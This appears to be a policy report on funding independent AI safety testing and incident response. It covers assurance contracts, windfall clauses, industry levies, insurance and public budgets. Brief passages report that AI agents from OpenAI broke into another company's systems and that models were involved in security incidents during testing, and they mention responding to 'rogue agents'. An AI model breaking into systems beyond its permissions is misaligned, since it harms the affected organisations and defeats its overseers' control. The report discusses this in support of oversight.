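A sponsor can promise contributors a refund plus a bonus if a campaign fails, which makes pledging worthwhile even then. The economist Alexander Tabarrok called his version the dominant assurance contract. Suppose the sponsor offers the four parties fixed charges of 50, 25, 16.7 and 8.3, and promises $1 million to each party that signs if any of the others refuses. A gains 10 by signing if the other three sign, and 1 if they don't. It gains nothing by refusing, because the facility needs all four parties. D gains 1.7 or 1 in the same two cases. Every party should therefore sign whatever it expects the others to do, which rules out the outcome in which nobody contributes.

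The sponsor can lose at most $3 million, since it owes nothing if all four sign. But it has to know the valuations well enough to set the charges. If the facility is worth only 7 to D, D will refuse to pay 8.3, and the sponsor will owe the other three $1 million each.

A more flexible version lets each party choose its pledge and pays a bonus in proportion to it. Write v for a party's valuation, g for its pledge and r for the bonus rate. When the total is just short of the target, a party can top up its pledge slightly and gain v − g, or leave the campaign to fail and collect r × g. It prefers success if

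v − g ≥ r × g, or g ≤ v / (1 + r).

The right-hand side is the most that a party will pledge before it would rather have the bonus than the facility.

| Party | Valuation | Limit at a 10% bonus | Limit at 20% | Limit at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 54.5 | 50 | 48 |
| B | 30 | 27.3 | 25 | 24 |
| C | 20 | 18.2 | 16.7 | 16 |
| D | 10 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 8 |
| Total | 120 | 109.1 | 100 | 96 |

With a 10% bonus, everyone pledging nothing is no longer stable, because any party could pledge, let the funding drive fail and collect the bonus. The parties will keep raising their pledges until the total is almost 100. Because their limits add up to 109, at least one party must still be below its limit, and it will top up its pledge. The facility therefore goes ahead in every stable outcome. A 20% bonus also ends haggling over shares, because the only stable pledges are then the proportional ones.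 A 25% bonus is too generous, because the limits then add up to only 96 and at least one party will always prefer failure.

The bonus rate therefore has to stay below the group's total gain divided by the cost, which here is (120 − 100) / 100, or 20%. The sponsor takes a risk because it doesn't know the total gain. If it offers 10% and the facility is worth only $90 million to the four parties together, they can each pledge slightly more than it is worth to them, keep the total just short of $100 million, and share almost $10 million of the sponsor's money. They run a risk too, because they have to pay if the total reaches $100 million by mistake. A lower rate limits the sponsor's loss and works even when the total gain is small. At 5%, the sponsor can lose no more than about $5 million, and the campaign should succeed whenever the facility is worth more than $105 million.

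For the illustrative $35 million budget, a 10% bonus would require a $3.5 million reserve, less than the AI Safety Fund paid out in either of its rounds. A foundation or a government could provide the reserve and would get it back if the campaign succeeded. Providing the reserve may be a better use of a small philanthropic budget than paying for a tenth of the facility directly, if developers together value the facility at more than $38.5 million.

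The calculation assumes that the parties know one another's valuations. If A thinks the facility is worth 40 to B when it is worth only 30, A may pledge too little and the campaign may fail. It also assumes that companies respond to small financial differences. A board might ignore a bonus of a few million dollars, or dislike being seen to profit from the collapse of a safety project.

Later versions deal with other weaknesses. Participants often wait until just before the deadline to see how little they need to give. In 2016, Chandra, Gujar and Narahari replaced the flat bonus with securities from a prediction market, which pay out if the campaign fails. Earlier contributors receive more securities for the same money, which gives participants a reason to contribute as soon as they arrive. Chandra and colleagues also describe a 2019 design by Damle and others that allows for people who would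 be worse off if the project went ahead. It runs one campaign for the project and another against it, and the project needs at least as much support as opposition. A safety facility might need this design if some developers expected its findings to hurt their sales.

### Promises of future profit

Under a Windfall Clause, a developer promises that if AI ever brings it extremely large profits, it will donate a significant share of them to good causes. It pays nothing now, and a company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing.

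*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack) models a race between developers to find out when they would gain from signing a windfall clause. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. The winner's expected payoff is s, and a loser's is (1 − e) × s. The term e, called enmity, measures how much a firm minds a rival's victory. A rival's victory is as bad for the firm as a disaster when e is 1, and as good as winning when e is 0.

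Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability and e is 0.5. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just over 0.2 below the leader's level, s, for a payoff of about s − 0.2. If it stays behind, it gets 0.5 × s. These payoffs are equal when s is 0.4, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Now suppose both firms pledge half the prize, and each regards the donated money as 20% as bad as a disaster. Write τ for the pledged share and w for this dislike of the donations. There is less to fight over, because half the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. Enmity falls to

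e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × w) = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.28.

The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it will give away half of what it wins. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

In the standard case that Bova and colleagues examine, two firms sign before they know which is ahead. Both gain even if they pledge the entire prize, as long as w is at most about 0.4. The more dangerous the race, the more they gain. But a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway gains nothing by signing.

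The clause binds only if every competitor signs, so it works like a threshold pledge, and one holdout could stop it. It also has to remain enforceable after one firm wins, when that firm might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues recognise this danger but mostly assume that firms can make the promise binding. They also assume that a disaster hurts every firm equally, but a firm that expected to escape the worst of it would have less reason to sign.

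A Windfall Clause might never pay evaluators anything, and it certainly won't cover their salaries next year. Its main benefit in the model is that developers take more care during the race. A shared safety facility could still be a sensible beneficiary, because signatories who value its work would mind the donation less, which lowers w and makes signing more attractive.

### Gifts of computing and access

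Developers can also contribute services, which are often cheaper to give than cash because computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle costs its owner little more than the electricity. If a developer could supply the $4.8 million of computing in the illustrative budget at half that cost, it could save the facility $4.8 million by spending $2.4 million.

OpenAI has offered this kind of support on a large scale. It is spending $1 billion on subsidised access to its AI security tools for organisations that run critical services and have few security resources, according to IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站：PHP 高危漏洞被修复，OpenAI 牵头协调全球发现 / 修复*. That is about 80 times the size of the open-source pool, but the two figures are hard to compare. If OpenAI counts the access at its normal prices, the cost to the company may be much lower than $1 billion. The value to recipients may also be lower, since many would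 not have bought that much access at full price. Some recipients may also become paying customers once the subsidy ends.

The European Commission has a more general arrangement for AI in science, called RAISE. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* describes how companies and foundations pledge models, computing, data, training or money to it. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind are among the first contributors. They have to show sustained support beyond their direct commercial interests, and an annual review will track what they deliver. A safety fund could copy the annual review, which makes it easier to notice when a donor gives less than it pledged.

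Gifts in kind can't replace cash, though, because staff have to be paid in money. The 47 specialists in the illustrative budget cost $14.1 million. A facility with plenty of donated computing but too few people to interpret the results would produce little, even if it looked well funded.

### Why developers give, and how to tell when it is failing

Some of these gifts make commercial sense. GitHub's business depends on open-source software, and all the donors to the Linux Foundation's pool gain if attackers find fewer flaws in that software. The donors also cite wider aims. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Anthropic's head of information security spoke of helping the world through the transition to transformative AI, and a Google vice-president called open-source security a shared responsibility. These statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company can describe almost any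 gift as public-spirited. Still, the founders and staff of AI companies may care about the people an accident would hurt and be willing to spend some profit on protecting them.

A designer needs to know why donors give, because their motive affects how they react to other people's money. Suppose a company gives $4 million because it wants a facility to have $10 million and others have given $6 million. If a government then adds $4 million, the company can stop giving and still get what it wanted. A company that gives for the warm glow (the satisfaction of giving, apart from what the gift achieves) would keep giving. One that wants good publicity may prefer launching a new fund to refilling an old one, since a launch attracts more attention.

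Companies may also give to discourage or influence regulation. According to 李, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. A threat of compulsory charges could raise voluntary contributions in the same way, but companies might stop giving once the threat faded.

Voluntary schemes usually decline gradually. Donors give generously at the start and then do not renew, while costs stay the same, so the fund takes on narrower projects. Some firms benefit without donating, and others offer services instead of cash. The AI Safety Fund shows several of these signs: no announced refill, a narrower plan for the remaining money, and two Forum members missing from the list of supporters. These signs alone don't prove free-riding. The donors may have intended a single gift from the start, or may have thought the research didn't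 merit more funding.

The programming language PHP shows how understaffed a widely used shared good can be. By industry estimates, about 70% of websites rely on it. Yet the PHP Foundation, which is funded by donations and grants, has one full-time employee, its executive director, according to DonanımHaber's *İnternetin yüzde 70'ine güç veren PHP, sadece 1 çalışanla ayakta kalıyor*. It also has 14 contractors, most of them part-time. The project receives almost twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, and the number of people working on it has not kept pace.

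In October 2026 the foundation released urgent fixes for two serious flaws in PHP. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort in which PHP's maintainers led the repairs, with help from OpenAI, the security company Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others. The episode shows that companies will help in an emergency even when nobody makes them. But emergency help is a poor measure of how well a scheme works, since the same companies had good reason to want more maintainers in place beforehand.

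A fund can find out earlier whether it is in trouble by asking for renewals before its money runs out, for example by running a threshold campaign with a 5% refund bonus a year ahead. If the campaign falls short, the participants may value the work at less than 105% of its cost, in which case the fund should cut the budget. But they may also have misjudged one another or been delayed by legal review. If other evidence suggests that the work is worth its cost, the organisers would still have a year to arrange compulsory charges or public money before they had to dismiss staff.

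## Charging developers by rule

Developers can save money by leaving a voluntary fund, which weakens it. A levy removes that choice, so the organisers don't need to offer refund bonuses or threaten to close a working facility. But they need a rule for how much each developer owes, and any rule gives developers some reason to change what they do or what they report.

### What the rule has to settle

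The law has to specify which firms it covers, such as every company that trains a model above a certain size or every company that sells one in a particular country. It also has to set a base (the quantity it charges for) and a rate.

A legislature would be slow to set that rate, a regulator has an interest in a larger budget, and the payers have an interest in a smaller one. The law should reserve the money for the facility. Otherwise, a finance minister could keep collecting the charge while cutting the facility's funding.

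| Base | What it discourages | How a developer can avoid it | What happens near a size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Selling AI services, though very little at a low rate | Recording AI income under another product or in another country | Firms delay or reassign sales |
| Training computation | Large training runs | Training abroad, or building on somebody else's model | Developers stop just below the limit or split a run in two |
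| Capital spending | Building data centres | Renting them | Firms lease the last building instead of buying it |
| Each model tested | Testing, and releasing models separately | Calling a new model an update | Developers hold test scores just below the line |

Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a firm can afford, but a company that gives its model away may have almost none. Training computation is a better guide to how dangerous a model is, but as training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually excludes models that it should cover. A charge per model suits the cost of testing that model but is a poor way to pay for everything else, because a developer that orders fewer tests also contributes less to incident response.

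### Raising 100 from three firms

Suppose the three developers from the earlier example have to raise $100 million for the facility. The revenue and computation figures are invented.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $30 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Units of training computation | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Charge at 0.2% of revenue | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million | $100 million |
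| Charge at $10 million a unit | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| What the facility is worth to the firm | $60 million | $30 million | $20 million | $110 million |

Under the revenue base, no firm pays more than the facility is worth to it. Under the computation base, A has a net gain of $20 million and B has a net loss of $10 million, because B trains as much as A but earns half as much. Charging B may still be right if large training runs make the facility necessary. Choosing a base partly means deciding whether to charge the firms that benefit or the firms that create the risk.

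Now suppose C halves its training computation. At a fixed rate, C saves $10 million and the facility is $10 million short. The law could instead fix the total and divide it among developers in proportion to their computation. A and B would then each pay about $44.4 million and C about $11.1 million. The facility would get its full budget, but A and B would pay more because C trained less.

Thresholds can cause larger distortions. If the law exempts runs of less than one unit, a developer can save $10 million by making a run 1% smaller. A revenue threshold matters less. A firm that crosses a $6 billion threshold would owe $12 million, but few firms would turn away a billion dollars of sales to avoid that.

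Exempting every firm's first unit removes the jump. The three firms would then have seven chargeable units between them, and the rate would have to rise to about $14.3 million a unit. The exemption should apply to a firm's total for the year, because an exemption for each run would reward developers for splitting their training into smaller runs.

### Levies in other industries

The European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. The European Commission estimates its costs, which came to about €45 million for 2024, and divides them among the companies largely by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

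Under that cap, a platform with 30% of the users would owe its full €13.5 million share of the €45 million only if it made at least €27 billion in profit. If it made a loss, it would owe nothing, and the others would have to make up the difference. Meta, which was profitable, complained about this. The same cap would work badly for AI, because a developer can lose money for years while training some of the most capable models.

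Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The court ruled that the Commission should have put its method of counting users in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block, instead of in the individual fee decisions. It did not object to charging platforms, and it kept the fees in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake. An AI levy based on computation would need similar rules for what to count, such as whether to include failed runs or later training of a model that somebody else built. Those rules should be in the law or in a properly adopted regulation before the first bill goes out.

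British gambling companies used to fund research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm through voluntary donations. These came to roughly £50 million a year, mostly from a few large operators, and the government noted that some companies gave as little as £1. In April 2025 a statutory levy replaced the donations. Operators now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, which the government expected to raise about £100 million a year. Half is for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research.

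Online operators pay the top rate of 1.1% and high-street betting shops pay 0.5%, so the rates roughly reflect the harm each kind of gambling does. An online operator that keeps £200 million pays £2.2 million. In 2005 Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but they left it unused for almost 20 years while donations continued. If AI developers have a voluntary safety fund, politicians will probably point to it as a reason to delay a levy.

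The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, charges drug companies per product. Since 1992, companies have paid it to review their applications. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, and companies also paid about $400,000 a year for each approved product. The annual fee pays the FDA's staff even in a year with few applications. A small company can get a waiver for its first application. The law also ties the fees to a minimum level of government funding, which makes it harder for Congress to cut its own contribution and rely on the fees instead.

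### What a levy cannot find out

A levy ends free-riding among the firms it covers. It can also cover the cost exactly if the law fixes the total rather than the rate. It fails the test of voluntary participation by design, although firms can still move training abroad or stay out of the market.

A levy does not establish how much safety work is worth buying. The three firms would pay the same $100 million whether the facility was worth $120 million to everyone combined or only $80 million. The legislature can ask the firms how much they value the facility, but their answers will depend on their shares of the cost.

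In the earlier example, each block of incident-response capacity costs $20 million. Suppose A, B and C pay 60%, 30% and 10% of each block. A then pays $12 million per block and B pays $6 million, which is what the third block is worth to each of them, so neither has a reason to oppose three blocks, the right number. C pays $2 million per block and would support three or even four.

If the shares follow computation instead, A and B each pay $8 million a block and C pays $4 million. B's third block is worth only $6 million to it, so B will lobby for two blocks. A firm that complains about the size of the budget may therefore be complaining about its share. A regulator that wants useful advice on the budget should try to set shares that roughly follow benefits, but doing this well requires the valuations it lacks.

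### Proposals for frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for a US standards body to test the most capable models. He wants it to have substantial funding, mostly from industry, so that it can pay for talented staff and large-scale testing. He doesn't specify a base, a rate or who would set either.

His model is FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so its fees work much like a levy.

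Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. The body could then refuse to test models from developers that hadn't paid, and few developers would give up the American market to save on fees.

The plan also leaves open how fees would affect behavior near the frontier threshold. The standards body would choose the benchmarks that make a model "frontier-class" and exempt models below them. If fees came with that status, a developer might hold down its scores to avoid paying, and a body short of money might lower the threshold to charge more developers. Hassabis expects frontier status to carry prestige, which would give developers a reason not to hold down their scores but wouldn't discourage the body from lowering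 the threshold. A legislature could deal with that by fixing the body's total budget, so that adding a payer would reduce everyone else's bill without increasing the body's income.

Hassabis told reporters for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body he proposed running before the end of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead prefers a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Industry could pay for either, so settling who has the final say wouldn't settle who should pay.

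Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was weighing a version of the idea, an AI regulator that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it. According to 李, the White House had drafted an executive order before opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stalled the effort.

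Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead with their own plan, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 says SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It might also run tests itself, partly because some of those involved doubt that the federal testing centre has the resources. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) also reports industry concerns that the centre lacks funding and expertise.

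Without a law behind them, though, SAFA's charges would be membership fees rather than a levy, and the free-rider problem would return. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. They could still use SAFA's published standards without paying, and if Meta's models become more capable, the founders will be subsidising a direct competitor.

### Laws that require outside checks

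Governments are also requiring or encouraging developers to let outsiders check their models, and those checks cost money. California's legislature has passed SB 813, under which a state agency must certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) compares this with a recent case in which the developer covered much of the cost. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

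Certification determines who may act as a verifier, but not how verifiers are paid. Three terms matter most in SB 813 and in the other state bills on verification, California's AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315: who pays the verifier, who chooses it, and whether the state recovers its costs from verifiers or developers. If a bill doesn't specify the first two, the developer will probably both choose and pay the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest.

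The federal FRONTIER bill, which OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes this requirement but mentions no fee, levy or public money to pay for it. The omission matters more than it would for a single test, because embedded evaluators would need salaries for as long as development continues. Firms also appear to pay separately under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Its signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

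Australia may be able to make a cleaner start, because it still has to draft its frontier AI law and could write the coverage rules and a levy together. In November 2026 its government announced a new regulator for frontier AI companies. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has yet to say which companies and models the rules will cover.

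When each developer pays for its own checks, nobody has to pay for the shared work. In the illustrative budget of $35 million, that work (test suites, the reporting channel, triage staff and the standby team) costs $12.8 million before administration. An auditor that works for one developer has little reason to write tests for the whole field. A verification law could fund the shared work with a reserved surcharge on every audit. The surcharge would also make developers want fewer or cheaper audits, unless the law fixed how many they needed.

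### Charging for risk

None of the bases so far directly rewards a developer for being careful. A firm that spends heavily on safeguards owes the same as a careless one with equal revenue. The US nuclear industry has a similar problem. According to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), the government set nuclear plants' indemnity fees by multiplying their maximum power output by fixed numbers. An operator could lower its fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely.

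Trout proposes that the government insure AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge them according to risk. Every developer above a threshold of computation would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. The threshold would be measured in "effective compute", which adjusts computation for improvements in algorithms, so the threshold would be less likely to go out of date.

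The fee depends on how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is. Suppose a government agency puts the harm at $100 billion and experts put the chance that a particular run causes it at 0.01%. The fee would be $10 million. If the developer could halve that chance by spending $3 million on safeguards, it would save $5 million in fees, so it would pay for the safeguards.

A government agency would estimate the harm, and a regular survey would estimate the probabilities. The survey would include developers, because they know things about their models that nobody else does. To reward honesty, Trout uses a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 40% of respondents say that a risk is high and they had predicted 25% on average,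 the "high" answer scores

ln(0.40 / 0.25) ≈ 0.47,

whereas "low", at 60% against a predicted 75%, scores about −0.22. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so answering honestly gives them the best chance of a surprisingly common answer. Even so, the method is truthful only on average.

Developers have a reason to lie, since lower risk estimates mean lower fees. Trout proposes making the rewards for honesty much larger, filling most of the survey with independent experts, and possibly ignoring a developer's estimate when calculating its own fee. Ignoring that estimate would remove the developer's reason to understate its own risk. But the developer would still have a reason to exaggerate the risk from its competitors, because higher fees would slow them down.

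Experts would also be guessing about events that have never happened. If their estimates ranged from 0.001% to 0.1%, the fee in the example could be from $1 million to $100 million. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute. Unless the fee also reflected each developer's safeguards, two developers with equally large runs would pay the same, much as two nuclear plants of equal power did.

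Trout would use the fees to support safety research, adding public money to whatever developers gave to projects they liked. This is attractive because developers would help to fund research that could lower their fees. However, a risk charge does not provide a reliable budget. If developers became twice as safe, the fees would halve, but a facility would still have to test every new model. It would be more sensible to fund the facility with a fixed levy and use the risk charge for research grants, which can shrink without forcing a laboratory to close.

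### Compulsory insurance

Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts a private insurer in the government's place. He favours a law that would make a few major developers insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would all use one specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it owned alone. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

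A mutual would have good reason to pay for shared research, because it pays for all its members' accidents. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would reduce expected claims by $4 million at each of five developers. No developer would fund it alone, but a mutual covering all five would save $20 million. If two insurers divided the market, one with three developers and the other with two, the larger would save $12 million and the smaller $8 million. The smaller insurer wouldn't fund the project, and the larger might hesitate because funding it would also help its rival.

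Insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else pays for the damage. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to counter this, for instance by inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. Insurers have often failed to do so, and some have underpriced risk to win customers. Giving the mutual a monopoly avoids that competition, but leaves developers with nowhere else to go if it is badly run.

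The bigger limitation is that an insurer benefits only from preventing losses it would have to pay for. If a policy covers up to $10 billion and an accident does $50 billion of damage, the mutual gains nothing from preventing the other $40 billion. It also gains nothing from preventing an accident so severe that nobody is left to make a claim. A mutual might therefore fund tests for cyberattacks or system failures generously but spend too little on the worst outcomes, which are the main reason for having the facility.

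### Objections to charging developers

A regulator that depends on an industry's money may end up serving that industry. A compulsory charge carries less of this risk than donations, because no single company can threaten to stop paying. But the companies can still act together when the rate comes up for renewal. The FDA's fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with drug companies over its performance goals, including how quickly it should review applications. An AI levy could have a longer term and adjust automatically for costs, which would make these negotiations less frequent. Hassabis also wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the standards body's board, though that wouldn't help much if the developers controlled the body's budget.

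Developers may pass the charge on to customers. At 0.2% of revenue, this would add at most about four cents to a $20 monthly subscription. Passing it on isn't obviously unfair, because customers benefit from safer models. A charge per training run is harder to pass on in the short term, since it doesn't make serving an extra customer more expensive. But if it is high enough, developers may train fewer models, which would also leave customers worse off.

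The effect on competition is more serious. A fee of $5 million per model is less than 0.02% of A's annual revenue in the example, but it is 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. Established companies might welcome such a fee. Charging a percentage of revenue above an exempt amount largely solves the problem, and waiving the fee for a small developer's first model would solve most of the rest. However, standards written by larger rivals could still shut out a start-up that pays nothing.

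Some would rather reward safety work than tax AI development. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give companies a 25% tax credit for safety and security research if they published the findings and spent more on it than in the previous year. This avoids the objections about passing on costs, but taxpayers would bear a quarter of the cost, and a company would still pay the other three-quarters for research that its competitors could read. The spending condition also discourages large one-off efforts. A company that raised its spending from $40 million to $60 million would qualify that year, but if it spent $50 million the next year it would get nothing, despite still spending more than its original $40 million.

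## Paying from government budgets

A tax credit lets companies choose the research. A government can instead pay for a safety facility outright and let everyone use what the facility publishes. Nobody in the country can then free-ride, because taxes aren't optional, and the evaluators don't need money from the developers whose models they test. A government that is courting those developers' investment may still have reasons to be lenient with them. The cost per person is small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a planned budget of £60 million a year, which is less than £1 per resident.

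The main argument against using tax money is that the public pays to manage risks that a handful of companies create. Free testing also gives developers no reason to limit how much they use. If a test costs $500,000 and a developer splits one release into four variants that each need testing, taxpayers pay $2 million instead of $500,000.

Taxes also cost the economy more than they raise, because they discourage some work and investment. American budget guidance long put the extra cost at 25 cents per dollar raised. At that rate, the $100 million facility in the four-party example would cost $125 million, more than the $120 million it is worth. But a levy on developers also discourages some activity, so any compulsory charge calls for care. Nobody knows the value of a real safety facility precisely enough for a 25% extra cost to determine whether it is worth funding.

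Industry seems content for taxpayers to pay. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, welcomed an increase in AISI's budget and noted that it had asked for one. It argued that AISI gives Britain technical expertise and influence abroad. That may well be true, but techUK's members also benefit from tests that taxpayers fund.

### What governments spend now

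The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests leading models before release, advises the UK and allied governments, and funds outside research. In October 2025, DSIT allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, a real cut of about a sixth for the same work.

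Even those amounts are not guaranteed. DSIT calls them a guide and says it may move money away from programmes that underspend or perform poorly. Parliament votes on the department's totals every year, and allocations may also change during the year as ministers find other uses for spare money (DSIT, 2026). AISI's £60 million is about 0.4% of the department's £15.2 billion capital budget for 2026/27, which includes research, so ministers could halve it with little effect on the department's total.

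In this case, politics helped AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it in October 2026. Spread over three years, that would raise AISI's budget by two-thirds, to £100 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, but a response team needs funding before incidents happen.

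Britain is now planning such a team. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Officials were also considering how organisations should report near misses. Later that month, the Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If the money has to last four years, it comes to £10 million (about $13 million) a year, roughly twice the $6.6 million for triage and standby staff in the illustrative budget.

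Other governments spend much less, or spend it on different work.

| Body | Public money | What it pays for | How secure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus the extra £120 million | Tests, research and grants | Ministers can move the money |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million a year | Voluntary tests and technical standards | Congress has to renew it every year |
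| EU AI Office | An initial €46.5 million | Enforcing the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models | The start-up money came from existing EU programmes |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Research and testing | A five-year commitment |

CAISI's allocation is about an eighth of AISI's, although most of the leading developers are American. CAISI has more resources than this suggests because it can borrow staff and equipment from its parent agency, NIST, but the small allocation helps explain why some in the industry doubt that it can do the job. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and gave it more work on national security and American competitiveness.

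The EU AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them, so it spends much of its money on enforcement. It contracts out some of its technical work. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

### Public funds with private partners

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Companies, foundations and other governments contribute to it. AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. In February 2026, new partners added £12 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*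 (2026) puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total.

The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries, at an average of roughly £450,000 each. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects won, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, and AISI oversees the selection. This arrangement lets a developer fund independent research without setting up its own grant-maker.

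Government backing did not make the fund permanent. The February announcement promised a second round, but according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Its earlier schemes were smaller. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* covered the launch of a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports 20 grants worth about £4 million for research on how AI affects essential systems such as healthcare and energy.

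The AI Biosecurity Lab, a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, will depend more heavily on developers. It is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the credits are counted at face value, the two companies could supply two-thirds of the laboratory's resources, and it would find the credits hard to replace if either company withdrew.

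### What happens when the money stops

Two American cybersecurity services show what yearly funding can do to a shared good.

The CVE catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that the company fixing a flaw, the program scanning for it and the hospital exposed to it all identify it the same way. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the catalogue since 1999 with federal money. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would run out the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, and the service continued without a break.

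After the scare, members of the board announced a new CVE Foundation so that the catalogue would not depend on a single government. The security company VulnCheck reserved 1,000 numbers so that it could keep assigning them if MITRE stopped. In May, the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database, which it had been building before the crisis. These backups make a total failure less likely, but they could weaken the catalogue, which is valuable because everyone uses the same numbers. CISA later promised to keep sponsoring the catalogue while it looked for other funding, and the catalogue stayed open after the extension ended in March 2026.

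The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) lost its federal funding in 2025. It shares cyberattack warnings among American states, cities, schools and other public bodies, and roughly 18,000 organisations belonged to it free of charge. In March 2025, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, cut about $10 million from the non-profit that runs it, the Center for Internet Security. A sister service for election offices closed. The non-profit kept MS-ISAC going with its own money, spending more than $1 million a month, until the federal agreement ended on 30 September. It then started charging for membership.

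CISA said it would support local governments directly with grants, free tools and advice, but the terms of its main cybersecurity grants for states and localities barred recipients from spending the money on MS-ISAC membership. The members most likely to leave are small towns and school districts, which have little money and often no security staff. They are also easy targets, so MS-ISAC may lose the organisations that need it most.

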